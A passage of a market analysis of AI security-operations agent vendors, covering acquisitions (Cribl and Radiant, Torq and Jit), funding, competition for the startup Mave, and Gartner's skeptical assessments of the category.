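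In August, the data company Cribl bought the technology of Radiant Security, one of the 18 vendors in SACR's ranking. Cribl argues that capabilities which once justified a separate product now belong on a shared data platform, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cribl buys Radiant Security's AI SOC tech* (2026). Cribl sells such a platform, so it has a commercial interest in that argument. Still, Radiant's software connected to customers' existing tools and investigated alerts automatically, much as Mave's does, and it became an application on Cribl's platform. The companies didn't disclose the price, so the sale could have been a good outcome for Radiant or a way out of financial trouble.

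Independents are also buying other companies. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Torq raised $140 million in January at a valuation of $1.2 billion, and in May bought Jit, a startup with its own technology for mapping a customer's systems. Torq's valuation and Corma's $1 billion valuation show that investors expect some independents to become large companies. Mave, with $34 million, therefore has to compete with much richer startups as well as with Google and Microsoft.

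There is too little evidence from customers to settle how Mave compares with Google. Mave's named customers show that some companies will pay for an independent product, and Google's page lists the University of California, Riverside, as a user of its platform. Neither vendor has published a comparison in which a customer tried both kinds of agent on the same alerts. Gartner placed AI agents for the SOC at the "Peak of Inflated Expectations" in 2026, according to Dropzone AI's *Our Take on the 2026 Gartner® Hype Cycle for Security Operations*. Dropzone sells such agents, so it has little reason to exaggerate that point.

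In an earlier note, from October 2025, Gartner called the claimed benefits "mostly unproven". The note, which the security vendor Sangfor has republished, includes Radiant in a list of 25 example vendors. Gartner also warned that larger companies might buy many of the startups. If a customer chooses Mave for its independence, an acquisition by one of the platforms could remove the main reason for the purchase. Gartner advised customers to prefer a one-year subscription.
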